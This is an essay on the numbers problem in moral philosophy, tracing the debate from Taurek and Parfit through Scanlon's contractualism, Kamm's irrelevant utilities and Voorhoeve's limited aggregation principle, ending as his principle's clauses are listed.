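# Should the numbers count? Taurek, Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve against adding up harms, and their critics

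## One drug and six dying people: Taurek against Parfit

In moral philosophy, the numbers problem is whether the number of people an act would help or harm is in itself a reason to choose it. The problem is clearest when a rescuer can save either a few people or many, but not both groups, each person would lose the same thing, and the rescuer has no special obligation to anyone. Most people think the rescuer must then save the many. The modern debate began when John Taurek denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) and Derek Parfit answered him argument by argument in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978).

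Taurek and Parfit both use an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Someone has a small supply of a life-saving drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth.

Utilitarians can easily explain why we should save the five. They hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, and if each life saved adds roughly the same amount, five lives add about five times as much as one. Tenenbaum observes in *Can't Kant Count?* (2023) that anyone who wants to maximise expected value can explain a duty to save the many just as easily. Both explanations rely on aggregation, which means summing benefits or harms to different people, so that many smaller ones can outweigh a larger one. The rival method, pairwise comparison, compares what David stands to lose with what each other person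 stands to lose, one at a time, without adding the losses together. Each person has a claim, meaning a moral call on the rescuer's help, which is stronger the more that person would lose and the worse off they would be. When the claims are compared this way, each of the other five is as strong as David's.

A numbers sceptic denies that the number of people affected is in itself a reason to help one group rather than another. Michael Otsuka, who introduced the label, points out in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* (2004) that such a sceptic can still agree that one must save somebody rather than nobody. The sceptic can also agree that one must save A and B together rather than A alone, since saving B as well takes nothing from anyone. The dispute is only about cases where helping one group means abandoning another.

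Elizabeth Anscombe had doubted the duty to save the five ten years before Taurek, in "Who is Wronged?", a two-page note on Foot's example. She argued that if the drug goes to the one, none of the five can complain of having been wronged. Taurek read the note only after he had written his own paper. Anscombe's position was milder than his. Daniel Muñoz, in *Each Counts for One* (2024), reads her as allowing that the five's greater number can be an intelligible reason to save them, even though it is permissible to save the one. She also thought that some reasons for choosing a group are bad, such as hatred of the others' race.

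### David's drug and the rescuer's friend

Suppose that the drug belongs to David. Hardly anyone would say that he must hand it over and die so that five strangers can live. Taurek argues that if David may prefer his own survival, then someone else who holds the drug may take David's side and choose what David would choose. His general principle is that a third party has no duty to spare one stranger a loss if doing so means that another stranger suffers a loss he would have had no duty to accept. Imagine a bystander who can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. The owner of the arm would be free to keep it, so in Taurek's view the bystander does no wrong by saving the arm and letting the other person die.

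Parfit begins his reply by arguing that the permission to keep one's arm is agent-relative, meaning that it belongs to the person whose arm it is, because that person would bear the loss. A bystander loses nothing either way, so he does not have this permission. Parfit also attributes to Taurek the assumption that most of us think we need not take on even a minor pain of our own to relieve a stranger's agony. If such permissions passed to third parties, a bystander would not have to relieve one stranger's agony rather than another stranger's minor pain, even when both were equally easy to relieve. Parfit could think of nobody else who held this view.

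This seems to me decisive against the argument as it stands, and the ownership of the drug makes matters worse for it.

 

Rob Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* (2006), changes the story so that six sick travellers find a first-aid kit in the wilderness and none of them has a special right to it. David might well then think it selfish to insist on the whole supply. Lawlor adds that even if we are permitted to save David, numbers could still matter, because saving the five could be the better act without being a duty.

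Taurek also argues for the same conclusion from friendship. In this version, the rescuer owns the drug and knows and likes David. Many people would think the rescuer may save him instead of the five. But if the five had a contract for the drug, or if they were soldiers and the rescuer an army doctor with the last of the army's stock, nobody would think that liking David cancelled the duty to treat them. Taurek concludes that if liking David is enough to permit saving him in the ordinary case, the rescuer never had an obligation to save the five.

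Parfit thinks that Taurek's argument depends on leaving vague how much the rescuer cares about David. If David is only an acquaintance, one can agree that the rescuer's preference for him is too weak to override a duty to save five lives, and conclude that the rescuer must save the five. If the rescuer loves David, his death would be a terrible loss to the rescuer, and morality may not demand that sacrifice for strangers. Contracts and military duties can require greater sacrifices than general duties of rescue do.

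The legal philosopher Charles Fried defended Taurek by considering rescues that require a heroic sacrifice. He argued that if nobody could blame the rescuer for attempting neither rescue, nobody could blame the rescuer for saving the one instead of the five. Parfit replied in *Correspondence* (1979) that a person might be free to do neither of two things and still be open to criticism for choosing one over the other. His example was a hero who could be criticised for saving Fried's umbrella instead of Fried's life.

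### Worse for whom?

A more basic doubt lies behind both arguments. People who would save the five usually say that five deaths are worse than one. Taurek has David ask, "Worse for whom?" It is worse for each of the five if they die, and worse for David if he does. Taurek says he can give no satisfactory account of what it would mean for either outcome to be worse in itself, rather than worse for someone. He also offers an argument that does not depend on this doubt. Anyone who judges one outcome worse in itself must admit that everybody ought to prefer the other. But David prefers the outcome in which he lives, and there is nothing morally wrong with him for that. So the deaths of the five cannot be a worse outcome in itself.

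Parfit answers each version. Suppose that no outcome is ever worse than another and that, special obligations aside, the only reason to prevent an outcome is that it would be worse. Then nobody has a reason to prevent even a disaster that is worse for everyone, a conclusion Taurek would not accept. On David's blameless preference, Parfit replies that a person can prefer the worse of two outcomes without any moral defect if they would die in the better one.

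Taurek's most lasting argument is that different people's losses do not add up. If six objects he valued equally were in a burning house, five in one room and one in another, he would fetch the five, because together they are worth five times as much to him. But when people are at risk, he cares about each loss because of what it means to the person who suffers it, and no one loses more by dying because four others, or forty-nine, die as well. "Suffering is not additive in this way," he writes, and many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

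Parfit points out that those who add up pains hold only that many small pains can together be as bad as a large one, not that anyone feels the large one. A single person could sensibly judge that having fifty minor headaches would be worse than having one migraine, meaning that the fifty involve more suffering. If fifty people each had one of those headaches instead, and each was about as bad, there would be about as much suffering as before. Taurek cannot object that different people's pains are impossible to compare, because he himself speaks of one person's pain as fifty times more intense than another's.

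Parfit found the same thought in C. S. Lewis's *The Problem of Pain*. Lewis wrote that if two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity *x*, nobody in the room suffers 2*x*, and a million fellow sufferers would add no more pain. Parfit replies that we could equally insist that suffering adds up only if it is felt at a single moment, in which case a lifetime of agony would amount to no more than its worst instant. He concludes that other people's suffering adds to the total, just as suffering at other times does.

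That argument refutes the claim about quantity. Taurek could still make the moral claim that the suffering of a million people, though it is more suffering, is no worse than the suffering of one, and Parfit takes this to be his real view. The comparison with a single life does not refute the moral claim, because fifty headaches in one life are worse *for someone* than a single headache, while fifty headaches in fifty lives are not. The dispute is about whether that difference matters morally. Parfit has shown that the meaning of the word "sum" does not force anyone to accept Taurek's view.

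### Urgent claims and bad outcomes

Many people who would save five lives rather than one would still spare one person agony rather than spare any number of people a minor headache. Taurek presents his treatment of David as a natural extension of that reaction, and Parfit takes the suggestion seriously enough to look for another explanation of the reaction.

One candidate is maximin, the principle that priority goes to whoever would otherwise be worst off. Parfit tests it with a two-day case. Yesterday each of many people was in agony, while one other person, Z, had only a minor pain. Today a helper can spare Z a day of agony or spare each of the many a day of minor pain. If the helper helps the many, Z will have had one day of each. If the helper helps Z, each of the many will have had one day of each. Over the two days, then, Z would be no worse off without help than each of the many would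 be without help. Anyone who still favours Z, however many the others are, needs a different reason. That reason cannot be that Z's agony involves more suffering than the minor pains combined, because a thousand of those pains would be worse than the agony if one person had to undergo them all.

At this point, Parfit concedes, a consequentialist (someone for whom right and wrong depend only on how good the outcomes are) may have to join Taurek and deny that pains in different lives add up morally. Others can avoid this, he suggests, because the urgency of a moral claim need not correspond to the badness of an outcome. A million minor pains might be a worse outcome than one person's agony, yet the person in agony might still have the stronger claim to be helped. Someone who thinks this can refuse to let one person suffer a great harm to spare many people trivial ones, and still save a million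 people rather than one when all face the same harm. Parfit leaves open which of the two positions is more plausible. Later defenders of limited aggregation, who let lesser harms count against a greater one only if they are serious enough in comparison, have built on his suggestion.

### Coins, lotteries and the Coast Guard

If all six people were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin, giving the drug to the five on heads and to David on tails. Each person would then have an even chance of living, which seems to him the best way to show equal concern. He would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five. Critics often take him to mean that everyone must toss the coin, but Muñoz notes that Taurek speaks only of what he himself would do. On this reading, a rescuer may toss a coin or simply choose to save either the five or David.

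Parfit grants that there is some reason to toss a coin, and when the choice is between one life and another, tossing sacrifices nothing. When the choice is between one life and five, he thinks it sacrifices too much. David's bad luck is a kind of natural injustice, and tossing a coin can only shift it to someone else. Lawlor gives chances more weight. With a million people on one side and a million and one on the other, he thinks tossing might be right, because giving everybody a chance could be worth more than saving one additional life.

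Taurek anticipates an objection based on a volcano that threatens an island, with a large crowd at the north end and a handful of people in the south. The captain of the only Coast Guard ship, who has read Taurek, tosses a coin and sails south. Taurek accepts that the captain should have gone north, but not because many deaths are worse than a few. The ship belongs to the islanders, who all have an equal claim on it, so the captain must follow a policy that all of them could have accepted in advance. They could all have accepted a policy of saving the greatest number, because before they knew where they would be when the volcano erupted, it gave each of them the best chance of survival.

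The figures for the six-person case support his claim. Jens Timmermann has defended a third policy, a lottery weighted by group size. Each of the six in effect holds one ticket, and if any of the five wins, all five live. The five therefore survive with probability 5/6 and the one with probability 1/6. Someone equally likely to be any of the six survives with probability (5/6 × 5/6) + (1/6 × 1/6) = 13/18.

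| Policy | Chance of survival if equally likely to be any of the six | If known to be among the five | If known to be the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lottery weighted by group size | 13/18 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Save the larger group | 5/6 | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows why the justification does not always apply. Suppose a few families have always lived in the south and know this when the islanders meet to pay for the ship. A policy of saving the larger number gives them no chance of rescue in the emergency they are paying for. They would rank the three policies in the reverse of the order an uninformed person would choose. Taurek thinks they could fairly hold out for equal chances, a lower premium or some compensation elsewhere, and that it would be sophistry for the northerners to tell them that more deaths are simply worse.

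Parfit agrees that charging David for a rescue service that will never come for him would be unfair. But it would be just as unfair if David stood to lose only his umbrella, and no one would toss a coin to decide between saving an umbrella and saving five lives. Parfit's remedy is for the five to pay David's share. So the unfairness is about who pays for the service, and it doesn't determine whom the rescuer should save.

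### Improving one person's chances

Zach Barnett, in *Save the Five* (2024), uses the uninformed islander to argue against Taurek. His argument starts with a case in which only one person, Alex, is in danger. Yesterday someone rolled a die, and nobody knows the result. One button saves Alex only if the die came up 1, and another saves him only if it came up any other number. Clearly one should press the second button, which gives him a 5/6 chance of being saved rather than 1/6.

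Suppose there are six people, numbered 1 to 6. A die roll has determined which one is on a small island, and the other five are on a large one. The rescuer, who does not know the result, has two buttons for each person, a worse one that gives that person a 1/6 chance of rescue and a better one that gives 5/6. That makes 64 possible combinations. Pressing all six worse buttons amounts to sending a ship to the small island, and pressing all six better buttons amounts to sending it to the large one. In every combination except all six better buttons, the rescuer could raise at least one person's chance from 1/6 to 5/6 without changing anyone else's. So the rescuer should save the five, and reaching this conclusion does not require adding one person's loss to another's.

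A follower of Taurek could insist on one of the mixed combinations. Pressing the worse button for just one person gives a 1/6 chance that all six live; otherwise, four live. Barnett replies that this sharply lowers one person's chance of survival merely to tie that person's fate to the fates of others.

The more natural response is to accept the result and say that Taurek's original case is different, because there the rescuer knows who is alone. Barnett asks what the rescuer has to know. Suppose the rescuer learns only that the person on the small island comes second in an alphabetical list of the six. It is hard to believe that learning this cancels a duty to save five lives, and a first name or a photograph hardly seems to matter more. Perhaps close knowledge of each person's life would cancel the duty, an idea Barnett adapts from Caspar Hare. Taurek's view would then apply only to people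 whom the rescuer knows well but does not specially care about, and not to strangers, for whom he proposed it.

One could object that the person on the small island is already there, so sending the ship to the large island gives that person no real chance. But in Alex's case the die had already landed too, and nobody would press the worse button for that reason.

### Does the view contradict itself?

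Other critics accuse the numbers sceptic of inconsistency. Otsuka imagines four people whose limbs are all paralysed, and a sceptic who has three pills. For each of the first three people, one pill restores both arms and further pills do nothing. For the fourth, the first pill restores one arm, the second restores the other arm, and the third restores a leg.

At first, the fourth patient has all three pills. If one pill goes to one of the other three patients instead, the fourth patient gets one fewer limb back and the other patient gets two back, so a sceptic who compares people in pairs should approve. The same reasoning supports moving the second pill and then the third, until each of the three has one. But the fourth patient could have had three limbs back, and each of the others gets only two. If the sceptic refuses to add, the fourth patient has the strongest claim, and all the pills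 should go back. By this reasoning, every distribution is worse than some other, so the sceptic cannot say what to do.

Kirsten Meyer replied that when everyone starts equally badly off and every harm is serious, no patient's claim is stronger than another's, so a lottery should decide. Yishai Cohen, in *Don't Count on Taurek* (2014), thinks that this ignores large differences between serious harms. In his view, a rescuer who can prevent only one of two terrible deaths should surely prevent the far more painful one. He rebuilds the cycle with amounts of suffering instead of limbs. He aims the argument only at those who, like Taurek, give numbers no weight at all, because people who favour weighted lotteries let numbers count to some extent and can escape it. Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman, in *Pairwise Comparison and Numbers Skepticism* (2007), defend pairwise comparison and call the threat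 of inconsistent choices illusory.

Taurek himself probably avoids the cycle. Each step requires a duty to prevent the greater of two harms to different people, and he denied such a duty when he held that a bystander may save one person's arm rather than another's life. He did accept that he would prevent the greater loss if the gap were wide enough, but only where he thought the person facing the smaller loss should want this too. So he can probably stay consistent by keeping the claim that Parfit found least believable.

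Taurek also faces a simpler difficulty that he cannot avoid. In *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* (2022), Muñoz considers a drug that can save either Betty or both Aaron and Alex. For Taurek, saving Betty is neither better nor worse than saving only Aaron, and neither better nor worse than saving both Aaron and Alex. Yet saving both Aaron and Alex is clearly better than saving only Aaron. These three judgments could not all be true if "neither better nor worse" meant "exactly as good", just as two people who are the same height as a third cannot differ in height from each other.

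Some of Taurek's defenders say that saving only Aaron is worse than saving Betty, because it lets Alex die for nothing. Muñoz answers that the problem returns in a larger case where several options involve a needless death. He instead replaces the single measure of value with one score per person, in the order Aaron, Alex, Betty. Saving only Aaron is (1, 0, 0), saving Aaron and Alex is (1, 1, 0), and saving Betty is (0, 0, 1). One outcome is better than another only if it is higher in some place and lower in none. The three judgments are then consistent. Muñoz limits the rule to harms of equal size, so it makes Taurek's view of the six coherent but doesn't settle what to do with Otsuka's pills.

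### Equality on both sides

Taurek and Parfit both end by appealing to equality. Taurek thinks a policy of saving the larger number fails to show equal concern for each person, just as a policy of saving people with high IQs first would. Parfit replies, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

Muñoz uses voting rules to argue that neither Taurek nor Parfit is entitled to the conclusion. A rule treats voters as equals if swapping two voters' names never changes the result. Majority rule, which resembles Parfit's way of counting lives, passes this test. Unanimity rule, which resembles Taurek's approach, also passes, since everyone has the same veto. To favour Parfit, one must also require that one more person on either side breaks a tie. T. M. Scanlon's argument for saving the greater number relies on the same idea. That requirement may well be right, but it does not follow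 from treating people as equals. A two-thirds majority rule doesn't meet it, and nobody thinks that rule ranks some voters above others.

Muñoz finds Taurek's view "extreme, bordering on incredible", but he conjectures that no convincing argument from neutral premises can settle whether the numbers count. He traces this thought to Taurek's reply to Parfit, published posthumously in 2021. Barnett quotes the conjecture and rejects it. A numbers sceptic can hardly deny his premise about Alex, but his argument from it covers only a rescuer who does not know which person is alone. The case of a rescuer who does know is still disputed, and a sceptic who wants to treat it differently has yet to explain why the knowledge makes a difference.

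## An injured technician and a football broadcast: Scanlon's objection to adding up

In 1978 Parfit suggested that one could save the greater number of lives and still not let many trivial harms outweigh one person's agony. *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), by the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon, sets out a moral theory meant to support both judgments. The book's best-known example concerns the second. Equipment has fallen on the arm of Jones, a technician in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, his rescuers must switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thought they should free him at once, whether a million people were watching or a hundred million.

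A utilitarian has to disagree once the audience is large enough. Some non-utilitarians also doubt the example. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, joked during that year's tournament that it fails as an appeal to common moral convictions. A reader of his blog argued more seriously that Jones needs relief from a harm, while the viewers merely miss a benefit. Some of the sympathy for Jones may come from that difference rather than from an objection to adding.

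### Objections from one person at a time

Under Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To test a principle for regulating conduct in general, one compares the objections each person would have to living under it with the objections people would have to the alternatives. If a principle burdens me, but every alternative would burden somebody else more, I cannot reasonably reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that this differs from weighing pleasures and pains because a reasonable person can withdraw an objection on seeing that somebody else's is more pressing, but cannot withdraw a pain for that reason.

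Scanlon limits the admissible objections to a principle in two ways. They must be personal, meaning that they concern how the principle would affect or treat someone. Pain counts, and so does being passed over because of one's race, but the badness of an outcome in itself does not. Each objection must also appeal only to what the principle implies for one person, whether the objector or someone else. Parfit calls this second limit the individualist restriction in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, a 2016 talk published in 2021.

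A principle that lets the rescuers wait would leave Jones in severe pain for an hour, while one that requires them to act now would make each viewer miss fifteen minutes of football. Jones's objection is far stronger than any one viewer's, so the rescuers must help him now. A larger audience means more objections but not stronger ones, and no viewer may object on behalf of the whole audience. Scanlon wrote that the sum of the viewers' pleasures has no weight because "there is no individual who enjoys these benefits". Taurek had said much the same about headaches, but Scanlon made the point part of a general theory of what makes acts wrong.

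### One life against five

The restriction causes trouble when everyone faces the same harm. Suppose the tide is rising around one swimmer on one rock and five on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock. The lone swimmer can object that a principle of saving the five leaves him to drown, and each of the five has the same objection to a principle of saving him. None of the five can add that four others will drown as well, because those deaths do not happen to the person objecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems that nobody could reasonably reject tossing a coin, since that gives everyone an even chance and any other principle gives somebody less. Contractualism would then require what Taurek said he would do.

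Scanlon wanted to avoid this result. Suppose A is on one rock, and B and C are on the other. If only A and B were in danger, the rescuer could save either, because B's need balances A's. If the rescuer may still save either side after C joins B, the rescuer is deciding as if C were not there. C could object that this fails to give C's life the same significance as the other two lives. So C's need must at least break the tie. Frances Kamm had already made a similar argument, in which she balanced each person on one side against one person on the other and let whoever was left over in the larger group help decide. Scanlon thought the argument ruled out weighted lotteries too. He saw no reason "to reshuffle the moral deck" once the rescuer has fully taken A's need into account.

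Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objected that the argument relies on a group's claim. B's claim and C's claim each only equal A's, so C tips the balance only when someone considers C's claim together with B's. Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, agreed, but denied that this makes Scanlon a consequentialist. If the rescue were dangerous, for instance, a contractualist would also weigh the rescuer's own claim not to drown. Rahul Kumar replied in Scanlon's defence that B makes no joint claim with C and just has the good luck to be in the same place. But, as Otsuka had objected, C's claim prevails only because B's has already offset A's.

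Iwao Hirose used another of Kamm's arguments. Saving A alone is as good as saving B alone, and saving B and C is better than saving B alone, so saving B and C is better than saving A. This argument doesn't combine different people's claims. But its first step assumes that saving A and saving B are exactly equal in value, which they aren't in Muñoz's ranking, where each person gets a separate score. The argument also depends on the goodness of outcomes, which Scanlon does not allow as a ground for rejecting principles.

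Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, questions whether C has a complaint at all. Even if the rescuer may save either group, C's presence makes a difference, because the rescuer may now save C and must do so if he saves B. The general form of the permission stays the same, but so does the general form of Scanlon's duty when a fourth person, D, joins B and C. The rescuer had to save the larger group before D arrived and still has to afterwards, yet no one infers that he is ignoring D. A defender of the tie-break could reply that C makes the *wrong* difference, but Doggett answers that the defender is then merely asserting the duty to save the many. His objection seems to me more damaging than Otsuka's, because it would stand even if groups were allowed to complain.

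### Parfit's patients

The tie-break also applies only when the competing burdens are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example of Parfit's in which one person will suffer agony for a hundred years unless a million others suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The one person has a stronger objection than any one of the million, since an extra day of agony is a serious burden. Yet few people would make the million suffer to spare the one. Scanlon had suggested that numbers might also count when one burden is not much smaller than another. Parfit therefore concentrated on cases where the difference is large.

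In two of them, doctors must choose between treating Jack and treating a group of other people. Everyone is 25, and the table shows the age each will live to.

| | No treatment | Treat Jack alone | Choose the other treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case One | Jack 30, others 70 | Jack 70, others 70 | Jack 30, others 75 |
| Case Two | Jack 30, others 30 | Jack 70, others 30 | Jack 35, others 35 |

In Case One, Scanlon's restriction favours Jack however many others there are. Parfit finds that fairly plausible if there are eight, twelve or twenty others, but too extreme if there are very many. In Case Two, the restriction still favours Jack, even if a million others would each die at 30. Parfit calls this "clearly false". He would choose the second treatment even if there were only seven others. Jack and the seven others would then gain five years each, or forty in all, exactly what Jack would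 gain alone from the first treatment. Since the totals are equal, they cannot explain Parfit's preference. He prefers the second treatment because the years go to more people who are equally badly off.

Parfit concludes that Scanlon misdiagnosed the utilitarians' mistake. They are right to count people, but wrong to think that the distribution of benefits makes no moral difference. He thinks Scanlon should therefore drop the individualist restriction and give people stronger claims the worse off they are. This explains Parfit's reactions to both cases, but it does not obviously protect Jones. However much extra weight his pain receives, enough viewers could still outweigh it, unless very small benefits are left out of the sum. Parfit hints at such a limit when he stresses that the others would gain "significant amounts of five years per person", but he does not develop it here.

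### What Scanlon gives up and what he keeps

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, an October 2025 paper for a colloquium at New York University, Scanlon called his earlier thinking about aggregation "mistaken in several respects". No published version or reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Scanlon now thinks that his theory's answer about the rocks conflicted with contractualism itself. He had earlier thought the trouble was that it was counterintuitive. Contractualist principles are supposed to be justifiable in light of everyone's reasons, and his method considered only the strongest reason on each side. He gives up this method, which he calls the "strictly bilateral" interpretation of reasonable rejection. He also grants Otsuka's point that neither of two people on the same rock, taken alone, has a sufficient personal reason to reject a principle that permits saving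 the single person. The complaint about making no difference does not give either of them such a reason, and Scanlon now sees it as a criticism of the bilateral method. He thinks this method also explains why Taurek's and Anscombe's views appeal, at least to contractualists.

He keeps the rule that an act is wrong only if some individual has a sufficient *personal* reason to reject any principle permitting it. A group still cannot reject a principle, so he considers the change compatible with the individualist restriction, properly understood.

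The new argument begins with one person weighing reasons, where adding is uncontroversial. A father is deciding whether to stay at work and revise a paper. His wife would like help with a project, and his daughter would like him to listen to her music practice. Together, these reasons can settle that he should go home, even if neither would alone. Similarly, the lone swimmer must consider the reasons of all five others when he asks whether he can reasonably reject a principle that permits the lifeguard to save them. Scanlon borrows from Kamm and Kumar the idea that equal reasons counterbalance each other. The lone swimmer's reason counterbalances that of one of the five, which leaves four reasons against rejecting the principle and none in favour. So the lifeguard may save the five.

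### Four people against three

It is harder to show that the lifeguard *must* save the larger group. Scanlon had faced this problem in an earlier essay but had not seen how to solve it. Suppose W, X, Y and Z are on one rock, and A, B and C are on the other. Could W reasonably reject a principle that permits saving A, B and C? Her reason to live balances A's, but B's and C's remain. She cannot cite the reasons of X, Y and Z, because they are not her own personal reasons. Her objection therefore seems to fail.

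Scanlon's solution is to look at all the effects of rejecting the principle. If W rejects it, A, B and C will die, but X, Y and Z will live. The reasons of X, Y and Z therefore counterbalance those of A, B and C. Nothing is left to oppose W's reason, so it becomes sufficient for rejecting the principle. The same argument works for X, Y and Z.

The argument gives the right results for other group sizes too. A member of a group of *n* people has *n* − 1 companions, whose reasons can offset those of everyone in an opposing group of *m* people if *n* − 1 ≥ *m*, that is, if *n* > *m*. When the groups are equal, one opposing reason is left, and it is equal in strength to the objector's own, so the rescuer may save either group.

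When W has companions, other people's reasons count less against her rejecting the principle, though her own reason to live is no stronger. Scanlon can therefore answer the question in the title of Anscombe's note, "Who is Wronged?" If the rescuer saves A, B and C, he wrongs each of W, X, Y and Z.

Scanlon accepts the argument's odd consequence that reasons *against* rejecting a principle add up across people while reasons *for* rejecting it do not. He thinks this asymmetry separates his view from utilitarianism, where every bit of happiness contributes to a single total. But it is hard to find a case in which the asymmetry changes what the rescuer should do. Scanlon says that extending his argument to unequal harms would require equivalences, such as the number of cases of paraplegia that counterbalance one death. Suppose, for illustration, that the number is ten. If eleven people face paraplegia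 and one faces death, each of the eleven has ten companions whose reasons counterbalance the death. Her own reason is then unopposed, and she can reject a principle that permits saving the one. If only ten people face paraplegia, her nine companions do not quite offset the death, and what remains matches her own reason, so the two sides are tied. Simple addition gives the same result in both cases.

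Parfit's Case Two is also no longer an objection to the new view. If losing five years of life can count at all against Jack's loss of thirty-five, enough patients can offset his loss, and each of them can then reject a principle of treating Jack alone. Scanlon can therefore reach Parfit's conclusion without letting the patients object as a group.

### Jones and the viewers again

If reasons can add up, however, the viewers' combined reasons could again outweigh Jones's. Scanlon now says it was a mistake to protect Jones by barring addition altogether. He argues instead that reasons add up only if they are *relevant* to the decision. He credits this idea to Kamm, whose own version concerns benefits too slight to count against a life.

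Scanlon argues that relevance does not depend only on how the harms compare in seriousness. The television company has led people to expect an uninterrupted match. They may have planned their evening around it, and cable customers may have paid for it. The question is then similar to one about promises, namely whether the technician's pain is a sufficient reason to break an assurance. Scanlon thinks it clearly is, so the company's obligations to the viewers lapse and there is nothing left to add up. He thinks the viewers' interests do matter when the company schedules routine maintenance. Its obligations then remain in force, so it should choose a time that interrupts as few people as possible.

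Scanlon then removes the assurance and makes the viewers strangers. If even the stronger reason based on an assurance could not make it unreasonable to demand Jones's rescue, a stranger's momentary enjoyment cannot either. He doubts that we must consider such enjoyment at all when someone else is in great pain.

This explanation may bring back the bilateral comparison Scanlon has just abandoned. We can easily agree that Jones's pain justifies disappointing one viewer, but a utilitarian would ask whether it justifies disappointing a hundred million, and would object if Scanlon cancelled the obligations to viewers one by one before adding them up. To answer, Scanlon needs a reason to settle relevance person by person when he no longer settles sufficiency that way. He may well have one, namely that relevance concerns what we owe to each individual, but the paper does not work it out.

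Scanlon acknowledges that he has no general account of when a consideration is relevant. He also knows of no satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh fewer greater ones, though he points out that other theories have this problem too. He describes relevance as "broadly speaking a moral question" and admits that this weakens a theory meant to explain moral judgments in terms of individuals' reasons. He thinks the theory avoids circularity as long as contractualism itself can settle what is relevant. He thinks it can in Jones's case but may not be able to in general.

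### How much adding is left?

Scanlon says that the revision narrows the gap between contractualism and utilitarianism. His theory now allows aggregation among relevant reasons, so it is a form of limited aggregation. It still differs from utilitarianism in what it requires of a rescuer, because it can exclude some benefits completely. It also doesn't need a complete scale of value, only a yes or no answer to whether a given reason is sufficient to reject a principle, despite the reasons against rejecting it.

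Other philosophers have tried to justify saving the many while staying closer to the original restriction. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, which Scanlon cites, proposes an individualist justification that makes the numbers count "without directly counting the numbers". It also leads to partial aggregation. Henning, in *Numbers without aggregation*, starts from the idea that the people in danger have a claim to a say in the rescue decision. Henning defends saving the greater number, with qualifications, without giving their combined claims greater weight.

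van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, had argued that Scanlon's followers must choose. They can count only relevant claims, which protects Jones but, according to van Gils, works only when there are no more than two competing groups. Or they can add without limit and bring in other values to make the results look less counterintuitive, which works for any number of groups but cannot fully justify the judgment about Jones. Van Gils recommended the second course. Scanlon has taken the first, without a rule for deciding which claims are relevant.

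## One death against many lesser harms: Kamm, Voorhoeve and limited aggregation

Scanlon now relies on relevance but has no general rule for deciding which claims are relevant. Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed one in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). He starts from two judgments that he thinks many people share, and his principle yields both. The first is that a rescuer should save a large enough group from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. The second is that a rescuer should save the one person rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Utilitarians must reject the second judgment, and anyone who always helps the person with the strongest claim must reject the first.

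As Voorhoeve admits in *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives* (2018), the evidence that many people share these views is rather weak. The most relevant study is an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at his university and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. It asked whether preventing some number of headaches should take priority over saving a young adult's life, and then the same about cases of paraplegia. Of the respondents, 63.9% said no for headaches and yes for paraplegia, 31.2% said no to both, and 4.1% said yes to both. But thousands of people received the link, and those who replied were probably already interested in the question.

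Studies of other groups give a less clear picture. In a survey of 827 members of the general public, which asked about a population of a million, 40% would cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than any number of people of paralysis in one foot. Only 7% would still choose the ten when the alternative was curing paraplegia. Some changed their minds when the population was the whole world, and Voorhoeve infers that about 19.5% hold the mixed view. He treats this as a minimum, since a paralysed foot is a serious harm. Among 42 American students the figure was 35.7%, but the researchers had asked which numbers would produce equal benefit, and someone can believe that curing many headaches produces a greater benefit without believing that it should take priority. Of 83 Spanish students, more than half would save ten newborns rather than treat 100,000 people for moderate pain, yet the median student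 would treat 225 people with a severe condition instead of saving the newborns.

### Kamm's sore throat

Frances Kamm came to the subject through a case with only one small harm. A drug can save either A's life or B's. If B gets it, enough will be left to cure a third person, C, of a sore throat. If every benefit counts, C's sore throat breaks the tie, so B gets the drug and A dies. In the chapter *Are There Irrelevant Utilities?* of *Morality, Mortality* (1993), Kamm argues that A and B should still have equal chances. She calls C's cure an irrelevant utility, meaning a real benefit that is too small to affect a decision when someone else has so much more at stake.

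Her reason combines an impartial view of the people involved with the view each has of his or her own life, which she calls "Sobjectivity". Impartially, A's survival is worth as much as B's, so one might treat the two lives as balancing and choose on the basis of the sore throat. But from A's own view, an even chance of survival matters enormously, and taking it away for the sake of a sore throat would not show A proper respect. Kamm does let a third *life* break the tie, so she needs some account of how large an extra benefit must be to do so.

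In later work she argues that no number of sore throats can outweigh a life, because anyone who is otherwise well has a duty to put up with a sore throat to save a stranger's life. It is less clear which harms she thinks can add up to outweigh a life. In *Morality, Mortality* she suggests that nobody has a duty to give up an arm for a stranger's life, and wonders whether the loss of many arms might therefore outweigh a death. But in *Intricate Ethics* (2007) she holds that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia cannot outweigh one death. Voorhoeve, in *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, calls that view absurd as guidance for a health service. He also points out that her argument from duty does not support it, since a person may save herself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life.

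### Aggregate Relevant Claims

Voorhoeve's own principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to be helped.
2. Claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more help would improve the person's well-being, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant unless it is too weak in comparison with the strongest competing claim.
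5. One should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

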